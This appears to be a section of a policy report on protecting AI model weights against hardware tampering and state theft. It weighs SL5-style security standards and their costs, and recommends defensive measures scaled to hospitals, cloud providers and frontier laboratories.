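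The draft is voluntary for companies, as is the SL5 standard. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 is a legal requirement with wider reach. It directs the Defense Department to write a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, covering supply-chain risks and tampering among other matters, and to add the framework to its contracting rules. The framework binds companies through those contracts, so a developer that sells nothing to the department doesn't have to follow it. The Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips are, but not on whether anyone has altered them.

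### Would state-level protection be worth its cost?

Supporters of early spending point to the value of what a state could steal. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a model able to automate AI research could lead to rapid further gains in capability, which gives rival states a strong motive to steal it or sabotage the work. A sceptic can reply that the same state could learn much of what it wants from people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts worried most about human intelligence, such as recruiting staff or getting them to reveal secrets in conversation. Tamper sensors can't prevent that. This weakens the case for hardware protection but doesn't defeat it, because a rival that has the ideas but not the weights must still pay for the data and computing power to train its own model.

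Another premise, which RAND accepts, is that strong defences elsewhere cannot make up for weak hardware, because an attacker needs only one route that works. The objection is that states will use easier routes first, and earlier evidence on interdiction supports this objection. Let a be the chance that an attacker succeeds over the network and b the chance that it succeeds through altered hardware. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Closing the hardware route lowers that chance by b(1 − a), so it helps less when the network attack is more likely to succeed.

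Suppose the network risk, a, is 60% and the hardware risk, b, is 5%. Closing the hardware route lowers the total risk from 62% to 60%, while cutting the network risk to 5% lowers it to just under 10%. After that cut, closing the hardware route roughly halves the remaining risk, to 5%. The critics are therefore right that a developer with weak networks should fix them first, as are the supporters who say hardware matters most to a developer that has already done so.

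Most developers probably still have a lot to fix in their security. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, and reports that in April 2026 unauthorised users reached a restricted model at the AI developer Anthropic through access given to a contractor. That breach did not depend on altered hardware, though a single case is little evidence of how often this happens. RAND found that more than 11% of some 20,000 reported US data breaches involved an organisation disclosing information by accident. Almost 12% had a physical element, probably including many lost or stolen devices but few altered servers.

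The argument for acting now, despite these weaknesses, is that waiting removes the option of reaching SL5 in time. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to give the government and industry that option in case SL5 becomes strategically important. Work on chips, secure buildings and a vetted workforce does need to start early because each takes years, but an operator could introduce cameras, escorts or sample inspections quickly. RAND recommends that organisations get each level working well before spending heavily on the next, but start slow items early if they may need a high level within a few years.

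Critics also doubt that developers would adopt such measures. Under the draft standard, nobody could write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several sites might become infeasible. A company that accepted these limits while its rivals did not could fall behind. The Task Force proposes starting now on the measures that take a long time to prepare and imposing the daily restrictions only when needed. Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, although the acknowledgements do not imply that they endorse it. Their involvement shows that companies are willing to discuss the idea, but not that they would accept the restrictions. If competition is the obstacle, a requirement that applied to every developer would address it better than a voluntary standard.

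Some experts gave RAND the most pessimistic objection to SL5, that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to the most capable states. Others thought SL3 was already enough against any attacker. These opinions contradict each other, but both imply spending nothing on SL5. Neither group has much public evidence.

The pessimists may be right about top-priority operations, but states carry out only a handful of those. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat RAND's estimate that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop. Measures that force a state to use one of its few top-priority operations are therefore valuable even if that operation would succeed. This is a stronger argument for SL4 than for SL5, because a state that badly wants a particular model may well use a top-priority operation to get it.

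Developers would also have to pay for protections before knowing whether they will need them. Suppose that designing protections into a chip costs a developer $50 million, that there is a 10% chance it will need them, and that they would then cut the chance of a successful theft by 20 percentage points. The spending breaks even if a theft would cost $50 million / (0.1 × 0.2), or $2.5 billion. RAND cites an estimate of nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. A company that valued its weights at that amount would not pay for the protections, though newer models have probably cost much more to train. A government worried about a rival's military use of the model might put the loss far above $2.5 billion. There is therefore a reasonable case for public funding or a legal requirement, and it is stronger than the case for expecting developers to add the protections on their own.

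### One server, a cloud company and a frontier laboratory

For a hospital that buys one eight-GPU server to run a model on patients' records, the likely attackers are criminals who scan the internet for exposed machines. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone altered the server in transit, and the resulting breach would cost $2 million, the expected loss is $200. Even a perfect inspection is therefore worth at most $200, and a specialist would charge far more to open and X-ray the server. The hospital should put the server's management controller on a separate network, replace the factory password and install firmware updates. These steps cost little and protect against attacks that happen every day. Buying from an established seller and running NVIDIA's attestation check are also worth the small effort.

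A cloud company with 1,000 such servers can spread fixed costs across them. If software that attests every machine and compares its parts with the factory's list costs $100,000, the company pays $100 a server, while the hospital would pay the full amount for one. At the same 1 in 10,000 rate, the cloud company has about a 10% chance of receiving at least one altered server, and one such server could expose many customers in turn.

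Customers who rent whole machines are a more frequent danger. Resetting the management controller and rewriting the network card's software between customers, and giving vendors' engineers temporary accounts, are therefore better uses of an operator's money than factory photographs. Inspecting a small random sample of deliveries would help against widespread tampering. Customers who cannot visit the building have reason to pay more for attestation that they can check themselves.

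A frontier laboratory should do all of this and then concentrate its money on the few machines that hold its most sensitive models. For those machines, it can afford the random selection, factory pictures and on-site spares described in the last section. It can also escort vendors and use hardware to limit outgoing data, measures that would be very disruptive across a whole fleet. Only a few companies buy enough accelerators to influence a chip's design, so it falls to the largest laboratories and cloud companies to ask chipmakers for better tamper protection before tapeout.

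Many laboratories rent much of their computing power. When a laboratory puts its model weights in a rented data centre, the cloud company has to protect them from the laboratory's attackers with defences it chose against its own attackers. The laboratory then has to either write supplier checks, escorts and inspections into the lease and pay for them, or keep its most sensitive models on machines it controls.
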